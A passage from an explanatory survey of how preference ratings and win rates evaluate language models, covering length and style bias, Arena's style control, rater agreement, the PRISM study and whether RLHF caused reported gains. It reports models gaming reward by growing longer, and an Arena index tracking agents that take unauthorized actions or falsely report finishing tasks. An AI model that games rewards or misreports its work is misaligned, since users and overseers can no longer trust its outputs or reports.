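| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters missed most of the factual errors in every row except the one for cautious answers, where they marked more than half as many as the researchers did. In the authoritative answers, they marked fewer than a tenth as many. As a result, they marked more errors in the cautious answers, although the researchers found twice as many in the authoritative ones. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

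The researchers' figures are rough. Each instruction had about 60 answers if the 300 were spread evenly, and the people checking them knew what the study was about. Still, a gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is hard to explain by sampling error alone.

Across all the answers, overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A correlation can't show which causes which. Raters may prefer assertive answers, or they may perceive answers as more assertive when they already think they are good.

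Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with models including Cohere's Command. At the same quality score, raters found Llama 2 more assertive. Instructions about tone also changed its responses more dramatically. When asked how to make sloe gin with no instruction about tone, its response included a warning that this might be illegal and a suggestion to look for alternatives. When the prompt called for an authoritative tone, the response described sloe gin as a delicious classic and began listing ingredients. But Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, by a different method, and the companies started from different base models. The study therefore doesn't compare models with and without human feedback, and it can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

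### How training magnifies a small preference

The evidence about length is better. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained versions of Meta's Llama 7B on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack contains technical answers, with preferences taken from readers' upvotes. RLCD contains better and worse replies that a language model was prompted to write. On WebGPT, training with a reward model increased the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230.

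To find out how much of the improvement in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the models' scores within each range. If training had improved the answers themselves, a 100-token answer should score higher after training than before. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained among answers of similar length.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

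reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

An answer of the target length L gets a reward of 1, an answer half that length gets 0.5, and an answer twice that length gets 0. As before, a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The win rates in the table are against the demonstration-trained model. The last column is for a baseline that writes eight answers and keeps the longest.

| Preferences | Reward gain left at similar length | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length formula | Win rate of longest of eight |
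|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on preferences, so a win over the demonstration-trained model does not prove that a model has learned what people value. The judges may still have responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model had to become more descriptive to write longer answers without straying far from its starting point.

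Language models imitating human raters produced these win rates, and the models may have their own bias towards length. Only WebGPT used preferences that people had given for the purpose. The 2% is also uncertain because the trained model's answers were so much longer than the originals that few were of similar length. A stronger penalty kept answers shorter, and the figure for WebGPT was then 15%.

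On WebGPT, the reward model relied on length far more than people had, because length is easy to learn. People had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers found that reward models learned little from most of the pairs. In the few pairs they made confident predictions about, the longer answer had usually won, and when those predictions were wrong, people had usually chosen the shorter one.

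The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues had a milder form of the same weakness. When people improved a summary by making it longer, the larger reward model preferred the new version about as often as human judges did, at 89%. When they improved it by making it shorter, human judges preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model did so less than two thirds of the time.

Balancing the data by length can sometimes fix this problem. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the Stack data until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting model wrote shorter answers than the model trained on demonstrations, averaging 148 tokens against 203, and beat the model trained on the full data 57% of the time. The same method failed on the other two datasets, and on WebGPT it produced a reward model that was barely better than guessing.

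### Subtracting the effect of length

If length inflates a win rate, we can try to estimate by how much. The usual method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ·Δlength)

Δlength is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the advantage from each extra unit of length. Even if A's answers are usually longer, the difference varies from prompt to prompt, so analysts can see whether A wins more often when its answer is especially long. They estimate γ and the scores together by finding the values that best fit all the choices. Setting Δlength to zero then gives an estimate of how often A would win if the answers were equally long.

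Suppose raters prefer A 70% of the time, and the typical difference in length contributes γ·Δlength = 0.4. A 70% win rate means the value inside σ is about 0.85. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.45, and σ(0.45) is about 0.61, so A would still win about 61% of the time if the answers were equally long. Its lead would fall from about 147 to 78 Elo points, which means length accounts for nearly half of the original lead.

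Stiennon and colleagues made this kind of length adjustment in 2020, using the logarithm of the ratio between the two summaries' lengths. Their feedback-trained models had learned to write longer summaries within the 48-token limit. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, length explained about a third of the gap between it and the demonstration-trained model. The adjustment lowered its win rate against the human-written references by about five percentage points, to the roughly 65% mentioned earlier.

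On the news articles, the feedback-trained model scored 0.84 points higher than the demonstration-trained one, and its summaries were 48 characters longer on average. The researchers estimated that another 100 characters would add 0.38 points to the demonstration-trained model's score and 0.87 to the feedback-trained model's. At those rates, 48 characters would account for between 0.18 and 0.42 points, or about a fifth to a half of the gap.

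These results rule out the strongest version of the view, that raters respond only to length. They also show that length can account for much of a gain even after researchers filter the data to limit its influence.

### Style control on Arena

Public voting is a harder test, because nobody trains the voters or pays them to check anything. The largest example is Arena, a website first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. By June 2026, it had over 10 million monthly users and had collected more than 82 million votes.

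In July 2024, voters on Chatbot Arena put GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, near the top of the rankings, above models that many users thought were better. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, examined the model's matchups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

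The following month, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, introduced "style control" in *Does style matter?* (2024). Style control adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, for length and for the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. Each term is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, so a difference between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than one between 500 and 520.

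Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual in normalized data, an answer one unit longer would beat an answer from an equally strong model about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be long.

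Effects of this size were enough to rearrange the ranking:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Format only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The changes in rank look more dramatic than they are because at least five models were tied for sixth place before the adjustment, so a small change in score could move a model several places. The top model stayed first. Style mattered most in choosing between models of similar strength, which is also when people are most likely to consult a ranking.

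Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models were more expressive than older ones, and later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

### When a longer answer is a better one

An adjustment for length treats all additional words alike. If someone asks how to treat a bee sting, one model might say to remove the stinger and cool the skin. A second might add the signs of a dangerous allergic reaction, and a third might instead add a paragraph on why bees matter to farming. Both additions lengthen the answer, but only the allergy warning improves it. The formula uses a single γ for every comparison, which averages over useful detail and padding, so adjusting for length takes away some of the credit the second model deserves.

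LMSYS acknowledged that the effect of length is hard to separate from that of quality. On a question that needs reasoning, for example, working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The group described its analysis as observational and hoped to run randomized trials, which could vary an answer's length or formatting while keeping its content the same. Arena accepts that emotional tone raises the same difficulty, since cheerful answers may also tend to be good ones.

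Summaries are another case where length is part of the task. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, whether a longer summary is better depends on how much a reader values completeness over brevity. Their raters valued completeness, and a length limit kept the models from writing ever longer summaries. A reader who wanted the main facts of a post would have been right to prefer a 45-token summary to a 30-token one that left some out. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until answers became repetitive.

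Format can also be useful in itself. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, but they can break up an argument that would be clearer in paragraphs. The right adjustment may therefore depend on the kind of request. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site's operators found in August 2025 that style had different effects on its search leaderboard than in ordinary chat. They went back to unadjusted scores for search while they studied the difference.

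Some influences on votes have nothing to do with merit. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into side-by-side comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its formula for each of these biases. This discards nothing useful, since being on the left can't make an answer better. Length is harder to correct for because voters sometimes favor a longer answer out of bias and sometimes because the added length improves it.

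It therefore makes sense to report both figures. The raw win rate is the better guide if all the extra length was useful, and the adjusted one if it was all padding. When a model wins on both, as the larger model of Stiennon and colleagues did, length alone can't explain its success. But the adjusted figure can still be too high, because the adjustment accounts only for features researchers thought to measure. Adjusting for length, headers, lists and bold text does not directly correct for the assertive tone that misled raters in Hosking and colleagues' study.

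### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had come second on LMArena. But the voters had judged an experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave chatty answers full of emojis, and Meta had released a different version. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version had been customized to appeal to voters. The released version later entered the ranking in 32nd place.

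The episode suggests that a company can gain many places by aiming at voters' tastes. It does not isolate the effect of style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues criticized the site more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They argued that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

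Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each have a score that is typically off by 10 Elo points through chance, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release, until enough new votes come in.

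Collecting new votes corrects for a version's lucky score, because the luck doesn't carry over, but it doesn't correct for a company choosing the version whose style voters like best, because new voters will probably like that style too. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the style makes the answers more useful, which can't be determined from the votes.

### Measures other than votes

In 2026, Arena added several measures that do not depend on votes alone. The first, in June, was a ranking of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or command line. Arena ranks them partly by what happens during the task, including whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again.

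In July Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of factual claims. Accuracy makes up 25% of the weight by default. To build the ranking, Arena labeled over 2 million claims from about 170,000 contests. It counts a claim as factual if credible sources on the internet support it (Arena, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026). The ranking addresses the complaint that voters don't check facts, but at launch it was off by default and users had to turn it on in a menu.

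Later in July, Arena also began to rank models using reward models trained on its users' votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). Such a ranking needs no new voters, but it can inherit past voters' taste for length or format, and the findings of Singhal and colleagues suggest that it might exaggerate that taste. In October, Arena launched an index of how often agents take unauthorized actions, attribute things to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. A pleasant tone should help agents much less on this index.

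Measures of behavior can also mislead. One of Arena's scores for agents recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, while one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge. Two weeks later it corrected a similar flaw in its score for command-line errors, which had measured how quickly a model recovered from errors and ignored models that made none.

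## The view that ratings record particular people answering a particular question

Adjusting a win rate for length or format assumes that raters have a preference about the substance of two answers and that style distorts it. Some researchers doubt that raters have a settled preference on every prompt. They see a win rate as a summary of what particular people chose, given particular instructions and a particular way to answer. Other people might have chosen differently, and so might the same people with a different response form.

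### How often raters agree

If one answer is simply better than another, careful judges should usually agree on which. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2 points) and researchers agreed with one another on 73% (±4). In the InstructGPT project, the raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and held-out raters, who supplied none, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

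Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices, so part of each figure is luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes that part:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When chance agreement is 50%, 73% agreement gives κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. The researchers' agreement was a little less than halfway between chance and perfect, even though they had written the rating instructions themselves.

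Researchers agreed less often on harder pairs. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest, which compared two summaries from the same feedback-trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which compared a demonstration-trained model's summary with a human-written one. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have brought out details that one researcher had missed, or one may have persuaded the other.

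*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the same data. Votes split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip, while all 22 votes went to the same summary of a post about dating a married man. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on the gap in quality between the two answers.

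Instructions also affect the ratings. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose, conciseness and style. They told raters to give more weight to the qualities near the top of the list, so raters who cared more about completeness than brevity were following instructions. For news articles, the team asked raters to care less about how smoothly sentences flowed, because the reference summaries had started out as bullet points. These decisions are reasonable, but a team that made different ones could have collected different preferences from the same people.

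### What imperfect agreement does to a win rate

Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, that each rater picks it with probability q, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If agreement is 73%, q is about 0.84. Even if a model gave the better answer to every prompt, raters would choose it only about 84% of the time, so we could not expect to observe a higher win rate than that. If the model gives the better answer on a share t of the prompts, we should expect

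win rate = tq + (1 − t)(1 − q)

Independent mistakes by raters pull every win rate towards 50%, so a model with the better answer on 81% of prompts could win only about 71% of the time. With enough comparisons, these mistakes don't change which model wins.

This calculation is only an illustration and can't be used to correct the published results, because the researchers mostly measured agreement on other pairs. The 73% agreement among researchers comes from pairs of summaries by a single demonstration-trained model and excludes cases where someone had no preference. Raters also agreed 73% of the time in the main test on Reddit posts, but that figure covers strong and weak models together. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 is slightly above the supposed ceiling of 84%. The margin of error could explain this, but raters probably also agreed more often than usual when one model was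 so much worse.

We can partly test the assumption of a shared verdict. In some of Stiennon and colleagues' training data, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. That is close to the 78% expected for the majority if raters make independent mistakes about a shared verdict. If everyone instead agreed on 44% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, single raters would still agree with the researchers 72% of the time, but so would the majority of three, because the majority of three random choices is also random.

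The real figure is much closer to the prediction for a shared verdict, so most disagreement on these summaries looks like individual variation around a shared preference. We can't tell from the calculation whether a rater in the minority made a mistake or wanted something different from a summary. The calculation also fails if raters share a bias, since they can then agree and all be wrong.

### Scores and choices can favor different answers

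Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the format of the question affects which answer raters prefer. They used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a model trained on demonstrations. One group of 13 raters scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments of each item and checked whether the scores implied the same winner as the choices. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of score result and choice.

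| | Chose neither | Chose answer 1 | Chose answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Higher score for answer 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Higher score for answer 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, so Bansal and colleagues describe about 60% of the feedback as contradictory. But the formats gave opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs. For another 45%, one format gave a winner and the other a tie. When both gave a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

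Some of this is ordinary disagreement between raters, because different people used the two formats. The researchers compared one rater's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, scores and choices agreed about 63% of the time. Both sides of that comparison combined several people's judgments, which should have produced more agreement, so the format probably does matter, but much less than the figure of 60% suggests.

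The raters' explanations suggest that comparing two answers can make different qualities stand out than scoring each one separately. For one pair, the people choosing between the answers preferred the denser one because the other seemed dull, while the people scoring them separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

In a second experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers that Alpaca had written to each of 553 new prompts. Some people scored these answers and those of an older OpenAI model, while others chose between the two. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

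| How people judged | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer | +5.0 | +4.3 |
| Choosing between answers | +5.3 | +11.2 |

Each reward model beat the other in the format it had learned from. However, 553 prompts are far too few to distinguish a lead of 0.7 points from chance. The clearer result is that the large advantage of training on choices disappeared when people scored the answers one at a time. Both reward models improved on Alpaca in both formats, so the format changed only the size of the improvement.

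### Different people, different rankings

Most of the studies so far used a few dozen raters or the visitors to one website. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. They asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good.

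The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in those with no set topic, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Any one of these shifts could be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues also found that the order of the top ten models was unstable even with random samples of 100 people.

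People from different groups also brought up different subjects. Older participants, for example, talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, so some of the difference between groups may come from what they asked. But people still disagreed when they asked the same thing, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked, in much the same words, whether God exists.

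Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. In the sample meant to represent the US population, even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% expected by chance. Choices made by 100 white participants suited the US sample as a whole better than choices made by a representative group of 100, but suited non-white participants worse.

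A single win rate can hide this kind of difference. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that prefers a new model 80% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that prefers it 30% of the time. The overall win rate is 70%, even though the smaller group usually prefers the old model.

### What people say they want and what they reward

Before their conversations, PRISM participants scored how much various qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, being factual and informative 89, and reflecting the participant's own values 54. Kirk and colleagues found that these general priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for particular choices. If ratings reflected the priorities, the people who cared most about a quality should have rewarded it most.

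*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined the gap using 29,347 answers and 1,396 of the participants. It compared only answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model had written them. Length, which the survey had not mentioned, was the feature most strongly linked to scores. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100, even though the models had instructions to stay within 50 words. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points and lists and headings added 1.9, while refusals and disclaimers lowered scores by 2.1.

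Length doesn't always have this effect. In the comparisons Bansal and colleagues collected, the chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

For each quality in the survey, Chen and colleagues picked a feature that software could measure. For being factual and informative, for example, they used the density of numbers and names. On average, people who said they cared more about a quality gave no detectable extra weight to the matching feature. But most of these features turned out to be poor measures of the qualities, so this result doesn't show that people don't know what they want. The density of numbers and names was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought an answer was.

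When the researchers instead measured each quality by what other participants thought of the model, people who cared more about a quality did give higher scores to models that were strong on it. The effect was small, averaging about 0.9 points, but specific, since it disappeared when the researchers matched people's priorities with the wrong qualities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also rewarded length less in later ones.

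People's ratings therefore partly reflect their priorities, but a company can't tell from the ratings alone which quality people were rewarding.

Chen and colleagues also found that knowing about a particular person hardly helped to predict that person's choices, even though people varied consistently in how strongly they rewarded length. A statistical model fitted to everyone put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, which may be too few to learn someone's tastes. But Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up, PRISM-X, in which Kirk and other researchers brought back 530 participants after two years. It also found that training on one person's preferences was only marginally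 better than training on everyone's. Much of what ratings record seems to be common to most people, at least among those who take paid online surveys in English.

### Ratings without a settled preference

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They apparently had no opinion, but answered because someone had asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings of language models are answers of this kind. They divide ratings into four types by what underlies them. The examples in the table come from PRISM, and in each, the same person gave different scores to the same answer.

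| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task requires an answer | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A confusing task or an inattentive rater | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
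| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers sorted these 44 cases by hand, and other people might sort some of them differently. They selected cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the counts don't show how common each type is among ratings in general. Some of the differences may have simpler explanations. For example, PRISM participants often scored several answers to the same message, and a plain greeting may look worse next to a warmer one.

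Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling the types apart by asking raters about the same thing more than once. Raters without a preference should give inconsistent scores when a question is repeated exactly. Raters who form a preference on the spot should be swayed by a change of wording. Reversing the order of two answers can expose raters who are rushing, and asking related questions can show whether someone has a coherent position. None of these checks will identify a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". Researchers would have to interview raters or compare groups of them to detect that difference.

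Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. It contained three pairs of prompts that, in one researcher's judgment, asked for the same thing in different words. In about 17% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

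These individual swings sometimes cancel out. On a pair of prompts about security research, 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average moved only from 48 to 49. On the reactor prompts, the average fell from 80 to 65. Adding more raters would fix the problem for the security prompts but not for the reactor prompts, where the wording moved people's scores in the same direction.

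Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average scores by over 13 points. To measure consistency without repeated ratings, they grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much random sets of that person's scores varied. They then split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. To imitate a small project, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority's verdict, counting a prompt as harmful if its score passed 50.

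The 13 points are the gap between the average scores of the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The figure for reversed verdicts may also be too high. In the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters counted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. Together, these are 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If that is where the figure comes from, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

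It is also unclear whether the filter removes noise or opinions. Some prompts about privacy are much more harmful than others, so a person who carefully distinguishes between them can look inconsistent. The less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores, so removing them makes the verdicts stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Because these raters judged how harmful a prompt was, not which of two answers they preferred, we can't infer from the result how much filtering would change a win rate.

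### When one answer is plainly better

Defenders of win rates can reply that most of these problems arise when the choice is close. If a base model rambles without answering the question and a feedback-trained model answers it, raters can choose between them without a precise idea of what helpfulness means. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree, accepting that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The unanimous vote in Gooding and Mansoor's example is also consistent with this reply, as is Bansal and colleagues' finding that scores and choices conflicted mainly on answers of similar quality. In the InstructGPT study, the held-out raters' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is hard to explain if raters' preferences were merely momentary.

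The reply is much weaker when the comparison is with a model trained on demonstrations, because that model also answers the question. The differences are then subtler, and the way researchers ask about them matters more. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the same reward model improved on Alpaca by 11.2 points when people chose between answers, but by 4.3 when they scored them.

Training also relies on close choices, even if the final test does not. Many of the pairs that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their reward models came from the same or similar models. On the hardest of these, researchers agreed only about 65% of the time (κ = 0.30). A model can therefore win clearly in the final test after training on judgments that were much less clear.

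Leaving out the disputed pairs would change what the reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen from Stiennon and colleagues' data by how much raters had agreed. The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement was worst at predicting new choices, but the best was trained on a mixture of clear and disputed pairs. They also correlated the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, where 1 would be a perfect match. For factual consistency, the model trained only on the clearest pairs matched the experts more closely, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.35 for the model trained on the mixture. The mixture gave a closer match for coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and relevance (0.74 against 0.51).

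Finally, raters can disagree about answers that are plainly different. If one model refuses a request and another complies, which answer is better depends on the rater's values and instructions. PRISM participants generally gave refusals lower scores, although Chen and colleagues found that the penalty was smaller in conversations about controversial topics. Raters told to put harmlessness first might well have preferred some of the same refusals. Even if each group always gave the same verdict, the win rate would depend on which group the researchers hired and what instructions they gave.

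## Whether the human feedback caused the gain

Raters preferred InstructGPT to the demonstration-trained model in 73% of comparisons. We can't tell from that result what made the difference, because training on preference ratings changes several things at once. The model gets longer, more expensive training on more prompts, and researchers spend time finding good settings for it. Any of these could raise the win rate even if the model learned little from the ratings.

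### What else differs between the models

According to Ouyang and colleagues, training the largest InstructGPT model took about twelve times as much computing power as training the baseline on demonstrations. InstructGPT trained on about 31,000 prompts, and its reward model on 33,000, compared with 13,000 for the baseline.

The two models also had different starting points. The researchers trained the baseline on the demonstrations for 16 passes. They started InstructGPT from a separate copy of GPT-3 trained for only two passes, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, and added more of this text during reinforcement learning. They found that the added text hardly affected raters' preferences, and that the exact recipe for the starting model didn't seem to matter much. These differences probably explain little of the gain, but the 73% isn't strictly a comparison of one model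 before and after training on ratings.

In the Reddit experiment, Stiennon and colleagues had 123,169 posts for training and testing the demonstration-trained models, but 287,790 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example summary, so the researchers could keep posts whose summaries they had rejected as too long, too short or otherwise unsuitable. The extra posts make it harder to tell what the ratings contributed. Being able to use them is also an advantage of the method, since prompts are much easier to find than prompts with good answers.

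The same researchers stored the weights of the demonstration-trained models at lower numerical precision than those of the other models, and forgot to correct this small disadvantage. They estimated that higher precision would have helped about as much as making the model up to 20% larger. That is too little to matter, because a feedback-trained model could beat a demonstration-trained one ten times its size.

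Researchers must also choose which version of each model to test. Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores to choose both the demonstration-trained baseline and the examples in GPT-3's prompt, so InstructGPT had to beat the versions most likely to please raters. A team without preference data might have chosen the baseline that best predicted unseen demonstrations. By that measure, the baseline stopped improving after one pass through the data, although further passes made raters like it more. The 73% may therefore understate how much preference data contributed to the whole project. Selection may also have helped InstructGPT, because the penalty that kept it close to its starting point was near the strength that gave the best human scores.

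### The missing demonstration baseline

To isolate the effect of the ratings, researchers could make three copies of a model trained on demonstrations. They would train the first on raters' comparisons of answers to a set of prompts, and the second on answers the same raters wrote to the same prompts in the same number of hours. Both copies would get equal computing power and equally careful tuning, and new raters would compare the results. The third copy, trained on randomly shuffled ratings, would show how much of the gain came from extra training of any kind.

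The second copy is the baseline that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford. Without it, we can't tell from their experiment how much of the gain came from using ratings and how much came from replacing Reddit users with trained, closely supervised raters.

A model trained by imitation can't be expected to do much better than its examples. A model that imitated the Reddit users perfectly would win about half of its comparisons with their summaries. The larger demonstration-trained model won 43%, so it was already fairly close to that limit. The feedback-trained models passed the limit, which is good evidence that ratings can make a model's summaries better than the mediocre examples it learned from. If trained raters had written the example summaries, however, the limit would have been higher, and we don't know how much of the gap between the feedback-trained and demonstration-trained models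 would have remained.

The InstructGPT results are partial evidence that human feedback caused the gain, because paid contractors wrote the demonstrations and raters still preferred the model trained with feedback to the one trained only on demonstrations. But the human effort was not equal, since contractors ranked several answers to each of more than twice as many prompts as they wrote demonstrations for.

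### FLAN and T0

Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with two copies of the largest GPT-3 that had been trained on far more examples, about a million each. One was the FLAN model mentioned earlier, and the other was trained on T0, a similar public collection. Both collections turn standard research tasks, such as classifying a review as positive or negative, into written instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, each plus or minus four points.

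Too little training is an unlikely explanation. The FLAN model's reward-model score levelled off after about 400,000 examples, and the researchers tested the version with the highest score, which was trained on 896,000.

The mix of prompts is a better explanation. Public collections favor tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and short-answer questions, so a model trained on them gets little practice at tasks like writing a story. Classification and short-answer questions made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also thought that public collections lacked the variety of real requests.

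The demonstration-trained baseline supports this explanation. It learned from customers' prompts and had no training on ratings, but raters preferred it to the FLAN model about 70% of the time and to the T0 model about 73%. Its lead over FLAN was about 149 points on the Elo scale. InstructGPT's lead over FLAN was about 220 points in the direct comparison, or 325 if we add up the leads at each step. So between just under half and two thirds of InstructGPT's advantage over FLAN was present before any training on ratings. Some of that portion may come from the contractors' style of answering as well as the choice of prompts.

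### What happens when training goes too far

Better evidence of cause comes from changing the strength of the training while keeping the reward model the same. In reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary this reward:

reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write that summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the demonstration-trained model would write it. The second term penalizes moving away from the demonstration-trained model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets training move the model further to increase the score.

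The average value of the logarithm measures how far the model has moved from the demonstration-trained model. For the final 6.7-billion-parameter model it was 14, so its summaries were typically about a million times more probable than they had been under the demonstration-trained model. In a summary of 40 tokens, that makes each token only about 1.4 times more probable. For one of the models that the researchers pushed much further, the value was 250, which makes each token about 500 times more probable in a summary of the same length.

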